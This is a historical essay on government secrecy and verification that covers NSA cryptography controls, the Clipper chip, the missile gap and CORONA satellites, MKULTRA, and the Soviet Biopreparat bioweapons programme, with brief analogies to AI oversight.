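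In April 1978, the US government imposed a secrecy order on three Seattle engineers who had designed a cheap voice scrambler, then lifted it that October. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal NSA article about the case. According to the article, two of the agency's directorates saw no need for secrecy because similar techniques were already public. A third wanted the order, and Inman, the NSA's director, chose to "err on the side of national security".

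The NSA could also influence research through funding, because it reviewed grant proposals for the National Science Foundation. It had let through the proposal that led to RSA because the wording was too general for reviewers to spot the threat. In 1980 it objected to new proposals by Rivest and Adleman and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. The Foundation funded both men but asked grantees to report results that might need classification.

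Inman also considered a law that would have let a government board restrict sensitive work for up to five years. It had no chance in Congress, so he tried persuasion. He visited Berkeley, where the discussion became less hostile after a university official asked the faculty to suppose that Inman was telling the truth. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director and warned of "serious dangers" from the uncontrolled spread of cryptographic information.

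The result was a voluntary system of review before publication. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the NSA could ask for changes or delays. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, objected that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from its applications, and feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

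By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. Hellman supported the scheme, and Shamir thanked the NSA for helping to lift a secrecy order on one of his patent applications. Researchers seem willing to accept some restraint if they can refuse it and are given reasons for it. But cryptography was an easy field to review. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject very well. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Review lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

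Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm had been smaller than he feared, because few customers outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. Having since seen the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly the new systems could protect companies. Hellman thought his predictions had been correct, but he also regretted that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right.

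### Bernstein and Clipper

Export law restrained cryptographers for longer than the secrecy orders did. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003.

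Bernstein could publish, but the case left no binding appeals ruling on how far the government may restrict technical publications, including AI research. Pressure for change also came from outside the courts. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, and the NSA came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

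In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for public use that would encrypt telephone calls with a classified algorithm designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. The government let a few outside experts examine the algorithm, and they found no weakness in it, but other researchers couldn't check their work. Many people also objected to the government holding the keys.

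In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a device that used the same system and found a serious mistake in the part that gave the government access, which, like the cipher, had not been openly reviewed. A user could keep the encryption and block the government's access, which was the main reason the government wanted the chip. Few people bought it, and officials gave it up within a few years. The NSA published the encryption algorithm in 1998, and academics have found no practical way to break it. As with DES, the cipher withstood open review, and secrecy had mainly prevented outsiders from confirming its strength.

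The US government chose the successor to DES through a public competition. In 1997 its standards agency invited designs from anyone in the world. It then published all 15 that qualified and asked cryptographers to attack them. Two Belgians designed the winner, which was announced in 2000. In 2003 the NSA approved it for protecting top-secret government information.

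## The missile gap and secret reconnaissance satellites

The NSA hid its abilities so that foreign governments could not measure them. In the late 1950s the Soviet government hid its missiles but also boasted about them, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a supposed large Soviet lead. By 1961 the United States was ahead. A secret American satellite programme helped to correct the mistake and later made it possible to limit missiles by treaty.

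### Boasts and guesses

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour, and in the 1950s no country could stop one in flight. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he announced in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. According to Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June.

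Foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and citizens who talked to them risked trouble with the secret police. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that for most of the decade Western agencies had no spies with access to the missile programme. The agencies could track test flights by radar and intercept the missiles' radio signals, so they knew a fair amount about how the missiles performed, but very little about the factories or launch sites. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, wrote that he would have preferred not to give numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out. His draft is reproduced in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

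Some of the early estimates of Soviet missile numbers were less firm than they looked. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. They used the same figures in 1958 with slightly later dates. A footnote in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the edition of the 1958 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, says that the agencies had picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet industry could do. A worried reader could easily mistake these figures for a prediction of what Soviet leaders would order.

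Analysts also thought a lack of evidence proved little. In November 1958 the CIA (1958) concluded that the early work on a force of 500 missiles would probably be too small for American intelligence to detect. This was reasonable at the time but became less so as the years passed and nobody found anything. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's missile branch, calculated from American experience that a force of the projected size might need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Air Force replied that the other agencies were missing the evidence. It had its own long list of suspected sites, which it did not share until the committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, demanded it in writing.

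The pace of testing was a better clue. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out only 15, and the panel concluded that they were not in a great hurry. But tests of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, continued, so nearly everyone assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Radar could track the missile's flights but could not reveal that decision. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but it was enormous and could not be kept fuelled for long.

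### The estimates and the American build-up

The table shows how many ICBMs American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have ready to fire. From 1960 the agencies counted launchers, since a missile without one has little immediate use. The agencies could not agree in August 1960, so the main figures for that month are the CIA director's. The last row gives the numbers Parkinson and Potter take from later analysis.

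| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100–500 missiles | Same | 500 by mid-1962 at the latest | Same |
| 1958 | 100–500 missiles | Same | 500 by the end of 1962 at the latest | Same |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
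| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Later known | 4 | | 91 | |

The Air Force usually gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Bird and Bird link this to money, because the Air Force would be the service countering Soviet missiles and stood to gain funding if there were many of them. The Army and Navy estimate of "a few" for mid-1961 was closest to the truth, but they also had budgets to defend, and the accuracy of their estimate doesn't show that they had better evidence.

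While the agencies argued, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Its first ICBMs entered service in 1959, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by the autumn of 1961. By the late 1960s it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

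Soviet secrecy caused only part of the American missile build-up. The Atlas ICBM had been a top priority since 1955, and the Navy began its submarine missile programme before Sputnik. The Kennedy administration also kept building missiles after it learned that the gap did not exist. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said that in 1961 he had needed to insure against a possible Soviet build-up, and that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He had reason to defend his own decisions, but his account fits the estimates. Soviet secrecy seems to have made the build-up larger, much as ignorance of the German programme had kept the wartime bomb project racing Germany after Germany was no longer a serious competitor.

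### Open Skies and the U-2

Before the missile gap began, President Eisenhower had proposed a way to reduce secrecy. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he suggested that the two countries give each other complete plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The proposal became known as Open Skies, and Khrushchev dismissed it as espionage. Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower expected him to accept. The exchange would have favoured the United States, because much of what Soviet aircraft could have photographed in America was already public, whereas American flights would have revealed where Soviet forces were and how weak some of them were. Moscow had raised the same objection to Baruch's survey in 1946.

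A year later the CIA began to take the photographs without permission. Its U-2 aircraft flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, but Soviet radar could track them. The Soviet government protested privately, since a public complaint would have shown that it could not stop the flights. Eisenhower worried about provoking the Soviets and spoiling a chance of arms control, and at the height of the missile gap controversy he halted the flights for 16 months. His caution may have helped relations in the short run, but it also left Americans guessing for longer. The 24 flights photographed the missile test centres well but missed most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles.

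On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, who was on his way to photograph two suspected ICBM sites. Parkinson and Potter think his pictures would have identified the launchers. The American government claimed that a weather aircraft had strayed off course, and Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended. The false story probably damaged trust more than silence would have, because it gave Khrushchev a public lie to expose as well as a violation of Soviet airspace.

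### CORONA

The CIA already had a replacement in development. In February 1958, Eisenhower had approved CORONA, a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. The government could not hide the rocket launches, so it needed a cover story. It announced the cancellation of part of an Air Force satellite project, secretly moved the work to the CIA, and presented the new satellites as a scientific programme called Discoverer.

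CORONA's camera used ordinary film. When the film ran out, the satellite dropped it in a capsule, and an aircraft tried to catch the capsule's parachute over the Pacific. Rockets failed, cameras jammed and capsules disappeared. In August 1960, Discoverer XIII returned its capsule but carried no camera. A few days later, Discoverer XIV became CORONA's first success, on the fourteenth attempt. It brought back 20 pounds of film, with more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

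The satellite pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and the first batch showed no ICBM sites. To rule out hundreds of missiles, analysts had to search most of the places where missiles could be. The test range helped them recognise what they were looking for. By the summer of 1961 they had found three launch complexes under construction, with pairs of pads that closely resembled a new type at the range. Those pads seemed to suit a smaller missile that the Soviets were still testing, so the sites were probably not ready for use. The most advanced site had been under construction for about two years, which limited how many others the Soviets could have finished.

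In September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the likely deployment areas and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, with the higher figure allowing for sites they had missed (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because it thought Khrushchev's aggressive foreign policy suggested that he had missiles to back it up, so his bluff influenced its estimate even after the photographs had come in. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian states that SS-6 deployment stopped at four launchers at a single complex.

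Other intelligence besides CORONA's photographs helped correct the mistake. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Analysts had also worked out that a new type of missile had exploded at the test range in October 1960, which made a large SS-6 force less likely. But a spy can lie or be misinformed, and Parkinson and Potter write that Penkovsky's word alone was not enough. The photographs gave the Air Force and everyone else the same evidence, though the Air Force could still dispute what it meant.

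### How satellites became acceptable

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced that American nuclear forces were stronger than Soviet ones. He did not mention the satellites. The speech reassured Americans and their allies, but Khrushchev also learned from it that his bluff had failed. The following year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his lack of ICBMs. Knowing the truth about a rival can therefore make relations more dangerous for a time if the rival depended on the deception.

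The Soviet government at first objected to spy satellites and in 1962 asked the United Nations to declare them unlawful. It dropped the demand in 1963. By then it had its own photographic satellites, which could watch China as well as the United States. It had also weakened its case by flying Sputnik over other countries without asking their permission. Satellites carried no pilot to capture and flew above national airspace, and the United States kept its pictures secret, which spared the Soviet Union the humiliation of seeing them in newspapers. The Soviet Union also had less weakness to hide as its missile force grew. Each side could see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack, and each would have put its own satellites at risk by attacking the other's.

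The two governments formalised this tolerance in May 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of ICBM launchers. Both documents allowed each side to check compliance by its "national technical means of verification", which chiefly meant satellites, though neither text mentioned them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide weapons in ways that impeded verification. Because nobody had to enter the other country, the negotiators avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked agreement in 1946.

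They also chose limits that satellites could check. Missile silos were large and did not move, so analysts could count them in satellite images. The same is true of the biggest AI data centres. Analysts could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the interim agreement did not limit them. Both countries soon put several warheads on each missile.

For satellites to steady relations, Washington had to know roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and Moscow had to know that Washington could count them. Otherwise Soviet leaders might have tried to bluff or cheat again. The American public needed to know at least the conclusion, because voters and Congress had been demanding more weapons. But the cameras, their resolution, the methods of analysis and nearly all the pictures could stay secret. The United States did not publicly confirm that it had photographic satellites until 1978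 and kept CORONA's pictures secret until 1995.

Some of this secrecy remained useful. In 1978 a former CIA employee, William Kampiles, sold the Soviet Union the manual for a newer satellite, and Soviet officers could use it to learn what they needed to hide. Other secrecy had little to do with foreign rivals. During the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, a Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, who were not supposed to know about them and knew less than the Americans did.

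### Secrecy and risky research

CORONA is also evidence that secrecy can help research. The Air Force had begun developing a reconnaissance satellite before Sputnik, but its Secretary, Donald Quarles, barred the team from building even a mock-up without his approval. He preferred proven technology and was under pressure to cut spending. Joseph and Poznansky argue in *Secret Innovation* (*International Organization*, 2024) that a secret agency can pursue ideas that managers in an open one would reject.

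Their model has a researcher and a manager. A pilot study has a political cost, k, because it may look wasteful or immoral, and putting the invention into use has another cost, c. Whoever takes each step bears its full cost, and the other person bears a fraction, x, because they work at the same agency. The pilot has a probability p of persuading the manager to go ahead, and the invention would then be worth V. In an open agency, the manager has to approve the pilot, and he refuses if p(V − c) is less than k. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot without telling him, and she does so if p(V − xc) is greater than k.

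For example, let V be 10, c be 5, k be 1.5, and p and x both be 0.2. The manager expects a gain of 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1, which is less than 1.5, so he refuses. The researcher expects 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8, so she goes ahead. They want the same things and have the same information, but she knows he will bear most of the later cost if the pilot succeeds.

The manager may prefer not to know about the pilot, even if he could find out without any effort. Once he knows, he has to stop the work or take responsibility for it, whereas if he doesn't look, he risks only a small share of the blame and may get a valuable invention. Joseph and Poznansky therefore expect secret agencies to abandon more ideas after a first test, but to produce more radical inventions from the few that survive. In this model, secrecy gives inventors a way around a sceptical hierarchy, at least at the beginning, whereas Kantrowitz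 thought it left them none.

CORONA supports the argument only in part. Officers who knew the U-2 programme proposed moving the satellite to the CIA after the Air Force underfunded it. But Eisenhower approved CORONA himself, and only after Sputnik had changed official opinion about satellites. Joseph and Poznansky accept that the period after Sputnik is effectively a separate case. By then, the Air Force might also have been willing to fund the satellite. Secrecy probably helped more by keeping the details from Congress and hiding the purpose of the failed launches.

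MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control, fits the model much better. In the early 1950s American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control people's minds, and they did not want to fall behind. No good evidence has emerged that either country could do it. In 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge of the research and exempted its $300,000 budget from normal financial controls.

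Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people who did not know they were taking it. In San Francisco, prostitutes brought men to a CIA safe house, where staff drugged and watched them. The team also experimented on prisoners overseas. Frank Olson, a civilian who worked for the Army, fell to his death from a hotel window in the weeks after the CIA secretly drugged him. Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticising his judgement, but it was not a formal reprimand and the experiments continued. The internal investigation of Olson's death did not cover the rest of MKULTRA.

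The secrecy that can protect a good but unpopular idea also protected Gottlieb from colleagues who would have stopped him. A senior official excluded from the regular reviews strongly opposed the work when he learned of it, and might have had it ended in 1957. Joseph and Poznansky argue that secret research works only if the researcher cares little about moral objections but reports the results honestly. Gottlieb seems to have met both conditions. After about a decade, he concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful. MKULTRA shows how secrecy lets researchers start work that a manager would forbid, but the programme produced no invention that could justify the harm.

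In 1973 Gottlieb destroyed the project's files on a verbal order from Richard Helms, who was by then the CIA's director. A Senate committee that investigated two years later could not establish everything the CIA had done or identify everyone it had drugged.

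## The Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that provided for no inspectors. A month later, they agreed to check each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites could not show what was growing inside a fermenter. When it signed the ban, the Soviet government had already decided to build up its biological weapons, and it did so in secret for the next two decades.

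### A ban without inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The convention does not list specific germs or set quantity limits, so a flask of anthrax that is legal in a vaccine laboratory could be illegal in a weapons plant.

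A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government refused to accept foreign inspectors on its soil until the second half of the 1980s. Inspectors would also have struggled to identify a weapons plant. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), a comparison of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, explains that these plants use much of the same equipment as dairies, breweries and drug companies, and that the buildings look ordinary from above.

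Western governments probably thought that an unverified ban on biological weapons carried little risk and was better than no ban, because neither side seemed to want the weapons. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in November 1969, after the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about using them.

### Biopreparat

Soviet military leaders lost some interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, when they had plenty of nuclear weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist with good connections in the Kremlin, changed their minds by arguing that the latest biotechnology could produce better biological weapons. A secret decree of 1971 launched the new programme, and another in 1973 set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially belonged to the civilian medical industry. Many of its institutes and factories made medicines and veterinary products, some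 of them for export. But a directorate of the Ministry of Defence funded Biopreparat, supervised its work and supplied most of its staff.

Smithson puts the whole programme at about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the military directorate and 10,000 on weapons against crops and livestock, so estimates of the programme's size vary widely depending on whether they cover only Biopreparat or everyone. Site counts differ too. Smithson gives 40 to 50 facilities in total, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts 47 outside the military alone. Much of the detail comes from one man, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. The CIA and the US Defense Department thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce, so his staff figures deserve some caution too, although Western visitors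 later found astonishing capacity at a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan.

Biopreparat's main research institutes were one at Obolensk, near Moscow, which worked on bacteria, and Vector, at Koltsovo in Siberia, which worked on viruses. Many of the scientists lived in closed towns that did not appear on maps, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, watched them constantly. The programme recruited top graduates from the best universities, usually by offering them what sounded like ordinary research on disease. The recruits found it odd that they could not talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and many guessed that the work was for weapons.

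Scientists who did well learned more in stages. At the second level of secrecy, they heard that their work would defend the country against an American weapons programme. At the third they learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons. Few knew everything that went on in their own institute. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing what the research was for. The staff had good pay and access to special shops, but many objected to the work and were afraid to leave.

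### What compartments did to the science

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a country can have the materials, equipment and scientific information for a biological weapon and still fail to make one. Success also depends on how a programme organises and manages its people, and secrecy makes both harder. She based this on interviews she and a colleague conducted with former Soviet and American weapons scientists.

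In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector's first years. Its staff included excellent virologists, and its director was a well-known smallpox expert, but none of them had made weapons. Even with training from specialists at an older Soviet facility, they spent about five years on experiments to learn how. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had needed about two decades because they started with nobody to teach them. The comparison is rough, since the two programmes worked in different periods and on different germs, but experienced teachers seem to have saved Vector a lot of time.

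Compartmentalisation often prevented that kind of help. A scientist who was stuck might not know that another institute had solved the same problem, or whom to ask. Managers could use secrecy to hide their failures, and covert programmes tended to promote loyal people over competent ones.

The Soviet programme had particular trouble when one institute developed a weapon and a distant plant had to produce it. Living organisms react to small differences in water, air and nutrients, and much of the skill of handling them is tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example, from open science, of a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare a cell extract. He eventually succeeded there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. He could at least ask his American colleagues what had gone wrong, whereas engineers at a Soviet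 production site often had no contact with the people who had developed the process, so they struggled to reproduce the institute's results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), describes the programme as "failed integration" in the title of its Soviet chapter. At Los Alamos, by contrast, Oppenheimer had the theorists and the explosives experts in one place and let them talk to each other.

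Even so, the programme achieved a great deal. According to Smithson, its scientists made strains of several diseases that resisted many antibiotics, created an anthrax strain that could overcome a vaccine, and combined genes from different viruses. Western scientists who later visited the institutes were appalled but also impressed that their Soviet colleagues had often done this work without modern equipment. The military produced about 20 tons of smallpox a year and planned to put smallpox and plague on long-range missiles. Stepnogorsk alone could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months.

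Most of the disease agents the Soviet Union could produce in bulk were older ones that its military had studied for decades. Some antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax also became weapons, but the newest agents had not reached production when the money ran out in 1991. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, since poor contact between research and production would slow the turning of new ideas into weapons. It doesn't prove that compartments caused the delay, because genetic engineering was new everywhere and Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected genetics and had the secret police on his side, had crippled Soviet biology for decades. The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

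### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. By Smithson's account, workers at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city, had failed to replace a ventilation filter, and dried anthrax spores escaped into the air. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The explanation was believable because anthrax had occurred among the region's animals since before 1917, and livestock south of the city fell ill that spring.

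The military did not tell the civilian authorities or the public what had happened, according to Dawn, and hospitals were told only to prepare for an unspecified infectious disease. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, after at least 20 people had died. Health workers burned uninspected meat at road checkpoints, which fitted the official story, but they also gave antibiotics to patients' families and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. An honest warning could have brought treatment sooner, though nobody can say how many people it would have saved.

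Western experts disagreed about the cause. American intelligence agencies concluded that the victims had inhaled spores from the military site, partly because a Soviet physician reported that the symptoms did not match infection through food or skin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was less certain and kept asking to investigate. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues found their account plausible but wanted more evidence. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* reports that Meselson said years later that careful design can make a "completely crazy story" plausible. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, told the same newspaper that he knew immediately that the story was false,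 but the people best placed to correct the foreign experts could not safely talk to them.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson's team worked in the city in 1992 and 1993 and published its findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Without hospital records, the team used a list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files. The team checked the names against gravestones, hospital lists and notes from 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and survivors. Preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax in three people on the list, and the autopsy notes added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. The team also documented 11 survivors.

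The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed the interviews about where each patient had been in early April. The team knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked. During the day, 57 of those 66 would have been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

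The team was able to date the exposure because five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended daytime classes for military reservists at an army base inside it. One man's diary helped to show that the course began on Monday, 2 April, two days before the first known patient fell ill. Weather records from the city's airport showed that in this short period the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it seldom did so again that month. Contaminated meat is unlikely to have made people ill along a line that matched one day's wind.

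The study settled where the anthrax came from but left other questions open. No patient was younger than 24, which the team could not explain. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. A US Defense Intelligence Agency booklet of 1986 had suggested ten kilograms, and the account Smithson uses gives about 100 grams. The amount matters because a small experiment could have released a gram, while ten kilograms would have pointed to large-scale production. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine. The map and the wind data proved that the official story about meat was false, but not whether the work inside had broken the convention.

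### Defectors and visits

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American intelligence had suspected a large Soviet programme for years, but the CIA's head of arms control later said that its estimates had gone "beyond the evidence too many times". Pasechnik could describe the programme first-hand. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited British and American experts to see some of the sites. According to Smithson, Gorbachev also ordered weapons work to resume once they had left.

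The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms had given the staff time to hide equipment and memorise cover stories. At Obolensk, their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine. At Vector, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then denied it. In Leningrad, the staff said that a special milling machine was for grinding salt.

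In January 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and promised to close the programme. Alibek defected to the United States later that year. In September Russia, Britain and the United States signed what became known as the Trilateral Agreement, which allowed visits to any non-military biological site and promised talks on military ones. In 1993 and 1994, British and American teams visited four Russian sites. They found reinforced production buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs and space for filling weapons. These findings supported Pasechnik's account of the past but did not show whether all the illegal work had stopped.

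The visits then ended, partly because each side could demand the same access as the other. Russian teams inspected two Pfizer sites in the United States, but Pfizer, worried about its commercial secrets, agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. In Russia, the parties argued over site boundaries, and the military laboratories stayed closed. Russia's account of its past programme was also much less complete than its partners had hoped. The United States and Britain had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed, and a Russian letter of April 1996 went unanswered.

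Western governments also paid former weapons scientists to stay at their institutes so they would not work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but later concluded that at some institutes the payments could keep whole teams together and preserve the shared skills a new programme would need.

### Defensive work that looks offensive

Many Soviet scientists wrongly believed that the United States was cheating too, though past events gave them some reason for suspicion. The Americans, British and Canadians had secretly developed biological weapons together during the Second World War, and Moscow expanded its own work when it found out. American intelligence may have strengthened the suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that double agents had fed the Soviets false hints of a secret American programme around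 the time of Nixon's decision.

It is less clear how far Soviet leaders believed the claim that the United States had a biological weapons programme. Biopreparat's director described biological weapons as a cheap way to surprise the Americans, which is a reason to build them whether or not the other side has any. The supposed American programme was the official justification for the scientists' work, and they had no means of checking whether it existed. Alibek got that chance in December 1991, when he visited four American sites with a Soviet delegation. He saw old bunkers and derelict equipment, and later wrote that the visit convinced him there was no American programme. Other Soviet officials cited the same bunkers and equipment as evidence that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve.

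In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects, which gave the government's critics better material. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had produced only harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists claimed had overcome a vaccine, because Russia had not supplied a sample.

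Officials said all three projects were defensive, which was probably true. But the United States had not mentioned the work in its annual declarations to other members of the convention, and it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections only weeks earlier. The bomb was the most awkward of the three because the convention's exception for protective work covers germs and toxins but does not clearly extend to weapons. If inspectors had found a similar bomb in Russia, American officials would surely have called it a violation.

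Defensive research often requires the same steps as developing a biological weapon. Scientists infect animals with a disease to test a vaccine, and they may grow a dangerous strain to find out whether existing drugs still work. The two kinds of research differ mainly in purpose, which outsiders have to infer from what the scientists publish, whom they let in and how much they produce. Secrecy removes most of those clues. Outsiders can still recognise a large offensive programme by the quantity it produces, since vaccine work doesn't require 300 tons of anthrax, but a small secret laboratory may look the same whether its purpose is defensive or offensive. Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation* summarises an article in which she argues that the biodefence programmes that grew up after 2001 may even encourage other countries to seek such weapons.

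Governments can reduce this suspicion by giving up some of their own secrecy. The agreement that the United States rejected in 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, would have sent inspectors to randomly chosen sites. Klotz (2019) points out that random visits would not have implied an accusation, and thinks they would have helped to answer false allegations like those Russia makes against the United States. In 2001, American officials objected that the inspections would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets. The Pfizer visits had already turned much of the American drug industry against inspections.

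### Finding a hidden programme

Western intelligence agencies had evidence of the Soviet programme that they did not know how to interpret. German wartime files had identified an island in the Aral Sea as a biological test site, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed military buildings there. In 1965 American analysts still declined to call the island a biological test site, partly because its test grids did not look like American ones. When Alibek described engineered germs after his defection, one American scientist dismissed the account as "sheer fantasy". His interviewers could not see why anyone would want to improve on diseases that were already deadly. They began to take him seriously when a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined them. Nixon was right to end that programme, but as its veterans retired, the United States had fewer people who could recognise a foreign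 weapons programme.

Overhead images were of limited use against such ordinary-looking plants, as they might be against a secret AI project in an ordinary data centre. The accident at Sverdlovsk and the two defectors revealed far more, but governments cannot count on accidents or defections, and defectors can mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence relied on a single Iraqi defector for its claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. Investigators later found that the laboratories had never existed.

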